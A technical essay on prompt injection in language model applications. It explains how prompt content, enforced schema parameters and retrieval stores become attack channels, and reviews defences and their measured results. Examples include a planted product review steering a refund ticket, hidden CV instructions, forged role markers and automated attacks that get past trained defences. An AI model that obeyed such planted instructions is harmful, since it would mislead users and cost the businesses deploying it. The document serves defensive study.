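# Prompt content, enforced API parameters and retrieved stores as attack channels in language model applications

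## How a language model application puts a request together

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. A language model application is the ordinary software around the model. It gathers text from several places, sends that text to the model with some settings, and acts on the reply. Support assistants, coding tools and email assistants all work this way. An attacker may be able to put hostile content in the text the model reads (prompt content) or in a setting that software imposes on the model's output (an enforced parameter). An attacker may also be able to put it in a document collection or a memory (a store), where it can stay for weeks until the application adds it to the prompt for a later request. Which of these routes are open depends on who writes each part of a request.

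### One customer question, start to finish

For example, an online kitchenware shop has a support assistant that answers questions using the shop's help pages and customer reviews. The assistant stores information about returning customers and sends the refund software a ticket in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that programs can parse. A customer writes that her nine-day-old kettle leaks and asks for her money back.

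The customer's message is a small part of what the model receives. Months earlier, a developer at the shop wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application puts at the start of every conversation. It tells the model to be courteous, refund within thirty days, and pass anything above £100 to a person. The developer also supplied tool definitions, which are short descriptions of functions that the model may ask the application to run, such as looking up an order. When the customer's message arrives, the application searches the shop's documents and fetches the returns policy, which staff wrote last year, and a review of the same kettle, which another buyer posted last week. It also fetches a note from its memory of this customer that she prefers refunds to store credit. The model itself wrote that note in the spring, when it summarised an earlier chat with her.

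The application then attaches request parameters, which are separate from the conversation. One limits the length of the reply, and another is a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted output format. The shop's schema requires an order number, a reason, an amount, and an action that must be "refund", "replace" or "escalate".

The model first generates a request for the order lookup. The application runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. On the next pass, the model generates the ticket. The refund software receives the ticket's four well-formed fields and pays out £34, without access to the conversation.

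| Part | Who writes it | When | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's developer | Months before | The prompt |
| Tool definitions | The developer, or an outside supplier of the tool | Before launch | Usually the prompt |
| User message | The customer | Now | The prompt |
| Help page | Shop staff | Last year | The document store, then the prompt |
| Review | Any buyer | Last week | The document store, then the prompt |
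| Remembered fact | The model, from the customer's earlier words | In the spring | The memory, then the prompt |
| Order record | The shop's order system | During the request | The prompt |
| Schema and other parameters | The developer, or software that builds them | Before launch, or per request | The software that runs the model |
| JSON ticket | The model | At the end | The refund software |

Neither the shop nor the customer knows the reviewer, but a paragraph the reviewer wrote is in the same prompt as the shop's refund rules.

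### From assembled text to a ticket

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The context window is the most tokens the model can process at once, counting both the prompt and the reply. The model keeps nothing of the conversation between requests, so the application has to resend whatever the shop wants the model to use, including the customer's previous message.

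Role markers are special tokens that label stretches of the prompt as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Developers train models to give the system's text priority over other text, but this priority is a learned tendency, and the markers are part of the same token sequence as everything else.

For each position in the reply, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

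$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats. $T$ is the temperature, one of the request parameters. If the only possible tokens were "refund" with a score of 2 and "replace" with a score of 1, "refund" would have a probability of about 73 per cent at $T = 1$ and about 88 per cent at $T = 0.5$. The scores depend on every earlier token, so a sentence in the review can change the probability of a refund just as a sentence in the system prompt can. To enforce a schema, the software gives every token that would break the format a probability of zero, whatever score the model assigned to it.

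A tool call is model output that names a function and its arguments. The model cannot run the function itself. The application reads the call, determines whether to execute it, and adds any result to the prompt as text.

The document search uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent passages so that passages on similar subjects lie close together. The application computes an embedding for every stored passage in advance, computes another for the customer's question, and fetches the *k* nearest passages. Engineers call this step top-*k* retrieval and the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In its basic form, the ranking ignores who wrote each passage, so a review that closely matches the question can rank above the official returns policy and enter the prompt in its place.

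### Jailbreaks, injections and success rates

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to produce something that its safety training should prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user is trying to break the rules of the company that trained the model.

Prompt injection is an attack on the application. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the flaw to developers combining their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. The injection succeeds when the application acts on the untrusted text as an instruction.

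Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types into the application, as when a customer talks a shop's assistant into refunding a two-year-old toaster. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, gives the example of a user who got a car dealership's chatbot to sell a car for one dollar. Neither is a jailbreak in the sense used here, because the user got past the business's rules and not the model's safety training. One message can be both an injection and a jailbreak, and many authors use the two words loosely.

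Injection is indirect when the attacker puts the instruction in material that the application reads for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate. Schneier describes an email assistant that follows instructions in an incoming message and forwards its owner's emails to a stranger. In the shop example, the attacker would be the reviewer, and the customer with the leaking kettle would be an innocent user whose question happened to retrieve the review.

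Researchers usually measure such attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Both the number of successes and the number of attempts depend on choices the researchers make. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection, undisguised to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They counted harmful content in 6 replies and reported a rate of 1.1 per cent. Another 25 replies were refusals that were longer and less formulaic than the stock apology, which made up the remaining 94 per cent or so. A crude judge that scored everything except the stock apology as a success would have counted 31 successes in the same replies and reported a rate of about 6 per cent.

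The task set matters at least as much. AdvBench consists of requests for harmful text, and a model that refuses nearly all of them may still grant a false refund because of a planted review, since a refund ticket contains nothing harmful to refuse. The success rate also depends on which stage of an attack counts as success. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as the first step in a sequence that runs through privilege escalation and persistence to the attacker's final objective. A study of the shop could count a success when the review reaches the prompt, when the model writes a false ticket, or when money leaves the account, and the rate would be lower at each stage. Allowing retries raises the rate. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of working on each independent try has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in a hundred tries. Rates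 from different studies are therefore comparable only when the studies use the same judge, tasks and permitted number of attempts, which they seldom do.

### Where the two "planes" come from

Writers on these attacks often call prompt content the data plane and enforced parameters the control plane. The terms come from telephone engineering, and security people use them because of their history there.

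In the 1950s the Bell System, the American telephone network, wanted customers to be able to dial long-distance calls, so switches in different cities had to signal to one another. In *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling*, Weaver and Newell (1954) described how to send these signals down the same path as the voice. A steady tone meant that a line was free, and silence meant that it was in use. The method worked on any line good enough for speech and needed no extra bandwidth or intermediate equipment. They chose a tone of 2,600 cycles per second for lines that could carry it.

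They knew that other sounds could imitate the tone. Their main protection was "guard action", a circuit that used energy elsewhere in the voice band to oppose the signal. Speech spreads over many frequencies, so it tends to trigger this protection even when it contains the tone. In one series of observations they traced 69 false signals, 48 of them to speech and 2 to an adult whistling. They treated false signals as accidents and tried to reduce them to a tolerable rate. A deliberate, clean whistle at the right pitch has very little energy elsewhere in the band, so a guard circuit has little with which to oppose it.

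Schneier recounts that in the 1960s John Draper found that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced a 2,600 Hz tone, which anyone who knew the trick could use to make free calls from a pay phone. AT&T, which ran the Bell System, could change the tones or keep them secret, but this class of attack survived each fix because commands and voices shared one path. Schneier credits Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, with solving the problem by moving the commands to a separate channel that a whistle could not reach.

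The Bell System had begun the move earlier, and fraud may not have been the main motive. Ritchie and Menard (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, date the first link of a separate signalling network, between offices in Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago, to May 1976. They promise faster, more reliable service. A companion paper, also titled *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (1978), cites the need for higher speed and much greater capacity.

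Schneier argues that language models have the same fault as old telephone networks but cannot be fixed the same way. Text meant only to inform the model arrives together with text meant to direct it, and users want this because an assistant whose behaviour did not change with what it read would be useless. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, also draws the parallel with in-band signalling. The comparison fits the prompt well, but Schneier takes it too far when he describes models as modifying themselves in response to input, since a prompt changes the output of one request and not the model's parameters. He also counts malicious training data as prompt injection, while most later writers treat the two separately.

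The term "plane" comes from the digital telephone networks of the 1980s. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, described a user plane and a control plane in its Recommendation I.320 (1984, amended in 1988). The user plane carries what the callers send each other, and the control plane carries the information that sets up, changes and ends their connection. Under the recommendation, the two planes have different functions but may share a physical carrier, as they do with in-band signalling.

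Computer networking adopted the idea and renamed one of its two parts. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) defines the control plane as the functions that tell network devices how to process and forward packets, and the forwarding plane, widely known as the data plane, as the part that handles the packets as instructed. It traces discussion of the separation back to Signaling System 7, among other systems.

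Zhang and colleagues applied the distinction between data plane and control plane to language models. Their data plane is the ordinary exchange of prompt and response, and their control plane is the set of format rules, such as a JSON Schema, that constrain the response. The analogy fits well in that the software applies the rules and the model cannot override them. It fits less well in that Signaling System 7 kept commands out of callers' reach, whereas a schema often travels in the same request as the prompt, supplied by an application component or an agent's back end. Whether an attacker can reach the schema depends on who can write to that component.

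## What separates the three channels

The parts of the kettle request differ in whether the model reads them or software enforces them, and in whether the application uses them immediately or keeps them to select later. The model reads prompt content in the current request. Software applies an enforced parameter whether or not the model would have complied. A store holds content that the application may select for a later prompt.

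Neither question is about whether the author is trustworthy. The shop's developer and a hostile reviewer both write text that ends up in the prompt, and in principle the developer's text has no power there that the reviewer's lacks.

### Where each channel enters the calculation

The difference between reading and enforcing is easiest to see in the formula for choosing a token. Constrained decoding, the usual way to enforce a schema, rules out some tokens at every step. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, writes it in essentially this form:

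$$q_t(v) = \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[v \in V_t]}{\sum_{u \in V_t} p(u \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to token $v$. $V_t$ is the mask, the list of tokens the schema permits at step $t$. The term $\mathbf{1}[v \in V_t]$ equals 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, and the denominator rescales the permitted tokens' probabilities to sum to 1.

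Prompt content acts through $x$ and changes $p$, while a schema limits the permitted tokens, $V_t$. Suppose each possible action on the shop's ticket is a single token, and the model gives "refund" 20 per cent, "replace" 30 per cent and "escalate" 50 per cent. A planted review might raise "refund" to 70 per cent, but the model could still generate either of the others. If someone deleted "escalate" from the schema, "refund" would rise to 40 per cent and "replace" to 60, and no wording in the prompt could bring "escalate" back. If "refund" were the only permitted value, its probability would be 100 per cent, however low the model had scored it.

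Other enforced parameters, such as temperature and the length limit, act elsewhere in the process, and the model has no say in them either.

A model may still be able to decline a request when a schema is enforced. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, warns that a safety refusal takes precedence over the schema, so the reply may not match it. A schema can also include a value for declining, such as the shop's "escalate", which lets the model avoid paying out while staying inside the format.

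The store has no symbol of its own in the formula. When the customer asks about her kettle, the application builds the prompt as roughly

$$x = [\,s,\; u,\; R(u, D)\,]$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is her message, $D$ is the document collection and $R$ is the search that picks the nearest passages. By the time the model computes its first score, the review is part of $x$ and works as any other text there would. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the process into six stages: outside sources, indexing, retrieval, assembly of the prompt, generation, and delivery of the response. The stored text enters the prompt at the assembly stage, before generation begins. So a store is a route into the prompt and not a third kind of input to the model.

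A retrieved store differs from the other two channels in when the attacker writes the text and how it reaches the model. An attacker who plants an injection in a review acts before the victim asks anything and can be gone by the time the attack takes effect. The review has no effect unless it ranks in the top *k* for questions the attacker has not seen, whereas a customer who types an injection into the chat knows that the model will read it. But a single planted review may reach many people. In an example from NVIDIA, an attacker with write access to a retrieval database planted text that made the model return a book title of the attacker's choosing, and such text could influence answers for every user.

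Most research on attacks through retrieved stores concerns planting content in the store. Xu and colleagues classified 64 attack papers by the first point in the process where the attacker acts. In 42 of them the attacker plants content before retrieval, in 5 the attacker manipulates the retrieval itself, and in 1 the attack begins with instructions in the retrieved text. The other 16 concern the extraction of private information. The survey excludes attacks that use only the prompt, so these counts do not show that stores are a more popular target than prompts. They also measure what researchers study, which may differ from what criminals do.

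### The channels side by side

| Channel | Who can write | When | Which checks see it | Can the model decline? | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt content | The developer, the user, and the author of anything the application fetches | Any time up to the request | Guards on the prompt, then guards on the output | Yes, but not reliably | One request, or as long as the application resends it | Usually the user of that conversation |
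| Enforced parameter | The developer, or any component that builds the request | With the request, or earlier in saved settings | Checks on the schema, if the developer has any, then guards on the output | No, except through an exit that the provider or the schema leaves open | One request, or every request built from the same settings | Everyone whose requests use the setting |
| Store | Anyone whose words the application indexes or remembers | Days or months before the request | Checks at the write and at selection, then the same guards as for prompt content | Yes, once the text is in the prompt | Until someone deletes it | Anyone whose question retrieves it, or one customer if the memory is private |

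The "who can write" entries describe what is possible in at least one application. Customers of the kitchenware shop cannot change the schema, but Zhang and colleagues list places where an outsider might: a malicious external tool, an agent's compromised back end, or an attacker-controlled tool definition in a pipeline that several customers share.

The two questions also allow a fourth combination, in which someone saves a setting and software enforces it later. The shop's own schema is an example, since the developer wrote it before launch. It still counts as an enforced parameter because it works the same way regardless of when it was written, and the application attaches it without searching for the most relevant one. However, anyone who could edit the saved copy could make a change that persists like an entry in a store and is enforced like a mask.

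### Developer text that the model only reads

The system prompt is prompt content, but it is the case that most often misleads people because its author intends it as control and training gives it some priority. Tool output is at the low end of that priority scale. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that it should inform the model but never command it. In the formula, though, the system prompt and tool output are both part of $x$. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice that creates no hard security boundary.

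The shop's rule that a person must approve refunds above £100 is in the system prompt, so the model usually follows it but sometimes may not. If the developer moved the rule into the refund software, an unapproved £250 refund would fail whatever the model had read. The rule would then be an ordinary application check, outside all three channels, because it would act after the model had finished generating.

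A tool definition describes a function that the application runs as software, but the definition itself is text. According to *SPA* (2026), tool names, descriptions and schemas typically go into the context of the model that plans which tools to use, and hostile wording there can bias the choice before any tool has returned a result. The same holds for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) observes that descriptions, documents and tool results all arrive in one shared context, in the same natural language as the agent's instructions.

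If the supplier of the shop's order lookup wrote in its description that the model should call it before every other tool, that sentence would be prompt content. It would not change the list of functions the application can run. A tool definition can also belong to two channels at once. In Anthropic's strict mode, the model reads the tool's description, while software enforces the schema for its arguments.

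### Schemas that the model also reads

A schema can influence the model through both the prompt and an enforced API parameter. Anthropic's service enforces the schema through constrained decoding and also adds a system prompt that explains the expected format. The prompt makes the model more likely to choose a valid reply even without the constraint, and constrained decoding guarantees the format.

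The two copies can contain different rules. The service cannot enforce numerical limits, so most of Anthropic's helper libraries remove them from the schema before sending it and write them into the field's description instead. Suppose the shop's developer adds a maximum of 100 to the ticket's amount field. The enforced schema then accepts any number, and the maximum appears only in the description, which the model may not follow. Helpers that validate the reply against the original schema will still catch a ticket for £250. A developer who converts the schema but sends it without such a helper has to write that check, or the limit won't be enforced.

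Each part of a schema has to be classified separately. The API enforces types, required fields and lists of permitted values, while the model reads descriptions as text. Anthropic notes that changing only a description does not make its service compile a new grammar. This is consistent with descriptions playing no part in the token mask.

A field name is set through an enforced parameter, but it can then work like prompt content for the rest of the reply. The mask forces a name such as "reason" into the reply, and the name becomes part of $y_{<t}$, where it influences the value that follows. Le found that rewording a field name could raise or lower a model's accuracy on mathematics problems.

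Zenity Labs' *Data-Structure Injection (DSI) in AI Agents*, a post from a security vendor's research group, describes attackers who place fragments of JSON or XML in the material that an agent reads, so that the model fills in fields its developer never intended. These fragments may look exactly like a schema, but they are prompt content because no software masks tokens to enforce them. The attack exploits the model's tendency to complete familiar patterns.

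### Forged role markers

A buyer might type the characters of a role marker into a review, hoping that the model will process the next sentence as the customer's own words. Software can distinguish these typed characters from a real marker by encoding them differently. In Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, the marker for the assistant's turn is a single reserved token, number 32001, while the same characters encoded as ordinary text become six smaller tokens. Willison (2024), a developer who writes about language models, used this example and complained that many implementations fail to keep the two separate.

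The tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, runs on the defender's server and determines whether a forged marker is encoded as a real one or as ordinary text. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured the effect of this difference by planting forged markers in tool results and changing only their encoding, with the characters kept identical and a control for the extra tokens. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned result. Encoding the markers as ordinary text cut the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four open-weight model families. On Qwen3-8B the drop was only 8 points, because that model could still recognise the forged turn from its wording.

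*Nameless Tokenization* (2026) examined 256 popular chat models and found that every tokenizer it could analyse turned marker text inside a message into the reserved token. A setting exists to prevent this, but markers could still be forged in 56.6 per cent of the models with it switched on, because it covers only tokens that the publisher has registered as special. The markers around tool calls and tool results are often not registered.

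A forged marker enters through $x$, whether its token is reserved or ordinary, and makes some replies likelier without changing the mask. It is therefore not an enforced parameter, even though server software supplies the reserved token. The reserved token's authority is learned, and Zhan and colleagues traced it to the single vector of numbers that represents the token inside the model.

Correct encoding is not enough either. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) combined imitation markers with text in the style of a user. They compared how often a model carried out a malicious task when the user asked for it with how often it did so when the request came inside a tool result. For GPT-5.4 the rates were 49.8 and 47.8 per cent, so the forged turn worked almost as well as a real one. For Claude Opus 4.8 they were 34.8 and 22.0 per cent.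 The comparison is useful because it separates a model's confusion about who made the request from its willingness to do the task. However, the test conditions favoured the attacker, who could insert any characters, whereas some real tools strip or escape certain characters.

### A prefilled start to an answer

Some services let a developer write the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. In an example from Anthropic's 2024 guide *Control output format (JSON mode)*, the developer supplies an opening tag for a poem, and the model continues with a title and two short verses.

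Text prefilled at the start of a model's response is prompt content, although it resembles something that software enforced because the model did not choose it. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) gives a formal account in which each new token either comes from outside, as a prefilled token does, or is drawn from the model's own probabilities. Once the prefill ends, it is just earlier text in $y_{<t}$. Every token in the vocabulary is available again, so the model may contradict or abandon the opening.

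A schema can act much like a prefill. If the shop's schema had a currency field whose only permitted value was "GBP", the mask would force those letters into the reply, and the text before the next field would be the same as if a developer had typed it there. A schema can also constrain every later field, whereas a prefill fixes only the start of the reply. Anthropic's service does not allow prefilling and enforced JSON output in the same request.

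### Old text: web pages and conversation history

Suppose the shop's assistant consults a kettle manufacturer's page on descaling. The page is prompt content if the assistant opens it during the conversation, but the text comes from a retrieved store if the shop copied the page into its document collection last month. The text and its effect on the ticket may be the same either way.

The practical differences are who can change the text and who can remove it. The manufacturer can change a live page between two customers' questions, and so can an attacker who takes over the site. A saved copy doesn't change, which protects the shop from later tampering but also preserves a hostile sentence after the manufacturer has deleted it. The shop can take its time inspecting a saved copy, but it has to inspect a live page during the request.

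Web search falls in between. A search engine keeps an index and selects from it by relevance, so an attacker must get a page into the index and then get it selected, as with the shop's own documents. Because somebody else runs the index, the shop can ignore a malicious result but cannot remove it.

Conversation history raises the same difficulty, because the application keeps earlier messages and sends them again. But it sends every message with each request until the conversation ends, rather than selecting some, and the messages affect only that conversation. The history is therefore prompt content that lasts for several requests. Once the application starts to search old conversations, or save facts from them for later use, the saved text belongs to a store. The note about the customer's preference for refunds became part of a store in the spring.

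Who keeps the conversation history also matters. If the customer's browser holds it and sends it back with each request, she can edit the assistant's earlier replies as easily as her own messages. Ye and colleagues cite attacks in which a user fabricates earlier answers to make the model appear to have already complied.

### Rival meanings of "control plane"

Writers disagree about which part of an application to call the "control plane". Zhang and colleagues use the term for the output grammar, such as a JSON Schema. Their usage draws attention to a setting that a guard misses if it checks only the prompt. But it can mislead, because it suggests that a schema only enforces constraints, when its descriptions are also text for the model, and it puts the system prompt on the data plane, which will surprise a developer who wrote that prompt to control the assistant.

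In an older usage, the control plane means the instructions, including the system prompt. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* argued in 2023 that control and data planes "are not separable" in language models because one prompt contains both. A later NVIDIA post traces both direct and indirect injection to this lack of separation, and *Where Does MCP Security End?* applies the same reasoning to outside tools. The essay on Schneier on Security makes the same point but uses the word "path" instead of "plane". This usage explains well why injection works, but nobody can find the control plane by inspecting a request, since any sentence belongs to it if the model happens to act on that sentence. The usage also has no obvious place for a schema, which is separate from the prompt when software enforces it.

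A third group of writers uses "control plane" to mean the machinery that decides what an agent may do. In *Brain API* (2026), the control plane interprets a request, applies policies and produces a plan, and the data plane carries the plan out. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term only for ordinary code, without prompts, that checks permissions and blocks listed commands. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) includes audit logs and recovery from failures in the control plane. This usage is the closest of the three to the one in computer networking, where the control plane tells devices how to handle traffic, and it gives engineers something they can build and test. It also fits designs described in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) that isolate untrusted content from the component that plans tool calls.

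However, an agent can follow a sound plan and still use a bad value. *SPA* separates control flow (which tools run and in what order) from data flow (the values that pass between them). An agent may make a bank transfer, as its user asked, but send the money to an attacker's account, and someone who checks only the plan would find nothing wrong.

The same event can have a different description under each of the three usages. Suppose a planted review leads the model to write £90 instead of £34 on the kettle ticket, after the usual order lookup and in valid JSON. In NVIDIA's terms, control has entered where the shop expected data. In terms of the plan, control is intact because the right tools ran in the right order, but the data flow is corrupt. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the attack took place on the data plane, and the control plane worked as intended.

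Zhang and colleagues' division is the most useful for tracing an attack, provided that it covers every setting that software imposes on generation, not only grammars. An investigator can apply it to a logged request by checking whether the content changed the model's probabilities or changed what the software allowed, without guessing what the model treated as an instruction. "Enforced parameter" is a safer name for the second channel than "control plane", which may lead a reader to assume that only the shop can write to it.

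## Prompt content and the missing boundary between instructions and data

An assistant that reads reviews has to let them influence its answers. The problem arises when a review contains an instruction and the assistant follows it. David C, in his post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers will probably never be able to prevent this completely. He supports this by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw that programmers did learn to fix.

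### The comparison with SQL

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. When a customer types an order number into the kitchenware shop's website, the site sends the database a command to find that order. If a careless developer pasted the customer's text straight into the command, a hostile customer could type characters that end the order number early and begin a new command, and the database would run it. This flaw is nearly thirty years old and can let an attacker copy or alter a whole database.

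A parameterised query prevents this. The site sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the customer's text separately, as the value for the gap. The database engine interprets the command independently of the value, so it treats hostile text, however it is worded, as an order number that matches nothing.

David C's case that language models lack an equivalent cure comes down to four claims:

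1. The model receives the developer's instructions and any outside text as a single sequence of tokens.
2. Nothing in the model's computation forces it to treat a token differently because of who wrote it.
3. Parameterised queries work because the database engine does enforce such a difference.
4. Language models therefore have no equivalent of a parameterised query.

He states the conclusion more cautiously, writing that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. The caution makes sense because facts about current models cannot rule out that someone will build a different kind.

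Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) draw the opposite lesson from the same history in *StruQ*. Pay phones, databases and web pages all suffered injection attacks when they carried commands and data together, and in each case the most robust fix was to send the two separately. *StruQ* proposes the same separation for language models.

A parameterised query both labels the customer's text as data in a way the customer cannot forge and ensures that the engine never runs text with that label. Researchers have made good progress on giving language models a label that is hard to forge, but the model still learns how to respond to the label in training, and most of the successful attacks described below exploit this learned response.

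### Marking the untrusted text

The simplest approach puts the label in the text itself. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) tested three ways of doing this, each with a warning in the system prompt not to obey the marked text. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after a document. Datamarking puts a symbol between all its words. Encoding rewrites the whole document in a scheme such as base64, which capable models can read.

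They generated 1,000 documents containing an order to reply with one keyword and nothing else, and gave them to OpenAI models of the time. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without any defence, the attack worked in 50 to 60 per cent of cases. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not hurt performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at them, but GPT-4 still performed well.

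Every attack in this experiment was a variation on one simple order, and none was designed to get past the markings. Hines and colleagues discuss attackers who know about the defence but did not test such attacks. They advise against plain delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbols can imitate them, and they suggest choosing a new random marker for every request. If the marker were five characters drawn from a set of twenty, an attacker would have a 1 in 3.2 million chance of guessing it, but the model could still follow instructions inside correctly marked text.

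Spotlighting may help mainly by disrupting the text of an attack rather than by labelling it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email. It attributes most of the benefit to the markers breaking up the attack's tokens, which makes the model less likely to read them as an order. If so, the markers give the model little information about who wrote the email, and an order that it can still recognise despite them might work as well as before. Hines and colleagues themselves write that they lack a clear understanding of why the method helps.

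### Two inputs, one sequence

Chen and colleagues built StruQ, a system that gives the developer one input for instructions and another for data. A program called the front end joins the two with reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that could be mistaken for one. If a buyer typed a fake token into a review, the front end would remove it before the review reached the model.

The model still receives one sequence, so David C's first claim holds here too. StruQ therefore also trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. Half the training examples are ordinary. In most of the others, the data contains a second instruction, sometimes after a fake answer that makes the first task look finished, and the correct response addresses only the developer's instruction.

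Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two small open-weight models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. In 208 tasks, they planted an instruction to print a certain word. The strongest handwritten attack, which copied the format of a genuine request, worked 96 per cent of the time on both undefended models and never on the defended ones. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2 per cent of the time against StruQ, and the quality of the models' ordinary answers hardly changed.

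Automated attacks tailored to each task did much better against StruQ. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the attack. StruQ cut this method's success rate from 97 to 9 per cent on Llama but only from 100 to 36 per cent on Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses the model's internal calculations to find a string of characters that makes the planted instruction more effective. It still succeeded against StruQ 58 per cent of the time on Llama and 56 per cent on Mistral.

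Chen and colleagues also attacked their own front end with markers that nearly matched the real ones, and succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. The tailored attacks did not depend on forged markers. About two thirds of the rewritten attacks were close in meaning to the developer's own instruction, which made the planted instruction look like part of the task.

### A label inside the model

David C's second claim, that nothing in the computation depends on who wrote a token, is a fair description of an ordinary model. The first step of the computation replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers, and the word "refund" gets the same embedding whether the developer or a reviewer wrote it. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change that step. If $e$ is the usual embedding of a token, the model uses

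$$e \;\text{ for instructions}, \qquad Re \;\text{ for data},$$

where $R$ is a fixed rotation by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in the embedding two at a time and turns each pair $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$, so $(0.3, 0.8)$ becomes $(-0.8, 0.3)$. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between data tokens, so the model can reuse what it already knows about how words relate. The application's software chooses which tokens to rotate according to where they came from, and a reviewer cannot undo the rotation by typing anything.

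Zverev and colleagues measured the effect by placing an unrelated instruction either among the developer's instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction when it appears among the developer's instructions but not when it appears in the data. Across six open-weight models, the rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over versions that had the same training but used text markers instead. None of the training examples contained an attack, so the improvement came from the change in design.

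The rotation also reduced the success of prompt injections, though unevenly. The average success rate across the models fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one benchmark of instructions hidden in text and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another. For Llama 2 7B, one rate rose from 45.3 to 50.2 per cent. These figures come from fixed sets of attacks. An attacker who searched for wording that works despite the rotation might do considerably better.

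David C is correct that no rule in an ordinary model enforces the difference between instructions and data, but Zverev and colleagues found that models do learn to represent it. They trained simple classifiers to guess from a model's internal activity whether a token belonged to an instruction or to data. In ordinary versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers became reliable after several layers, so the model had computed the difference from context. With the rotation, the classifiers were right every time from the first layer.

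Models learn the distinction between instructions and data unevenly. Zverev and colleagues identified a pattern of activity that normally accompanies instructions. In the ordinary model, it appeared on 39 per cent of the tokens in orders planted in data, where it should not have appeared at all. ASIDE's rotation reduced this to 15 per cent. When they gave the planted orders unrotated embeddings in an otherwise identical test, the model carried them out almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself causes some of the resistance. But a database engine never runs a parameter as a command, and ASIDE falls far short of that because the model still has to learn what the rotation means.

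### Training models to rank their sources

Model developers have put much of their effort into that learning. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the system prompt priority over user messages, and user messages priority over tool results such as web pages. They compared a model without this training to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights.

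They used two kinds of training example. In the first, the instructions were compatible. For instance, they split a request for a twenty-line poem in Spanish into its parts, put the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if there was no other way to proceed.

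Robustness improved by up to 63 per cent, and by up to 34 per cent on types of attack left out of the training. Describing the ranking in a system prompt, without the training, helped far less. The trained model also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues did not test attackers who adapted to the training, and they expected powerful attacks to still work.

They could have stopped more attacks by training the model to ignore all lower-ranked instructions, but it would then have ignored a customer who asked for a reply in Spanish. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, give a formal rule for which instructions to honour. The ranking now runs from the system to the developer, the user and then tools. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible replies and $C_i$ the set that would satisfy the role ranked $i$. Going down the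 ranking, the rule is

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In other words, a lower-ranked instruction counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked one.

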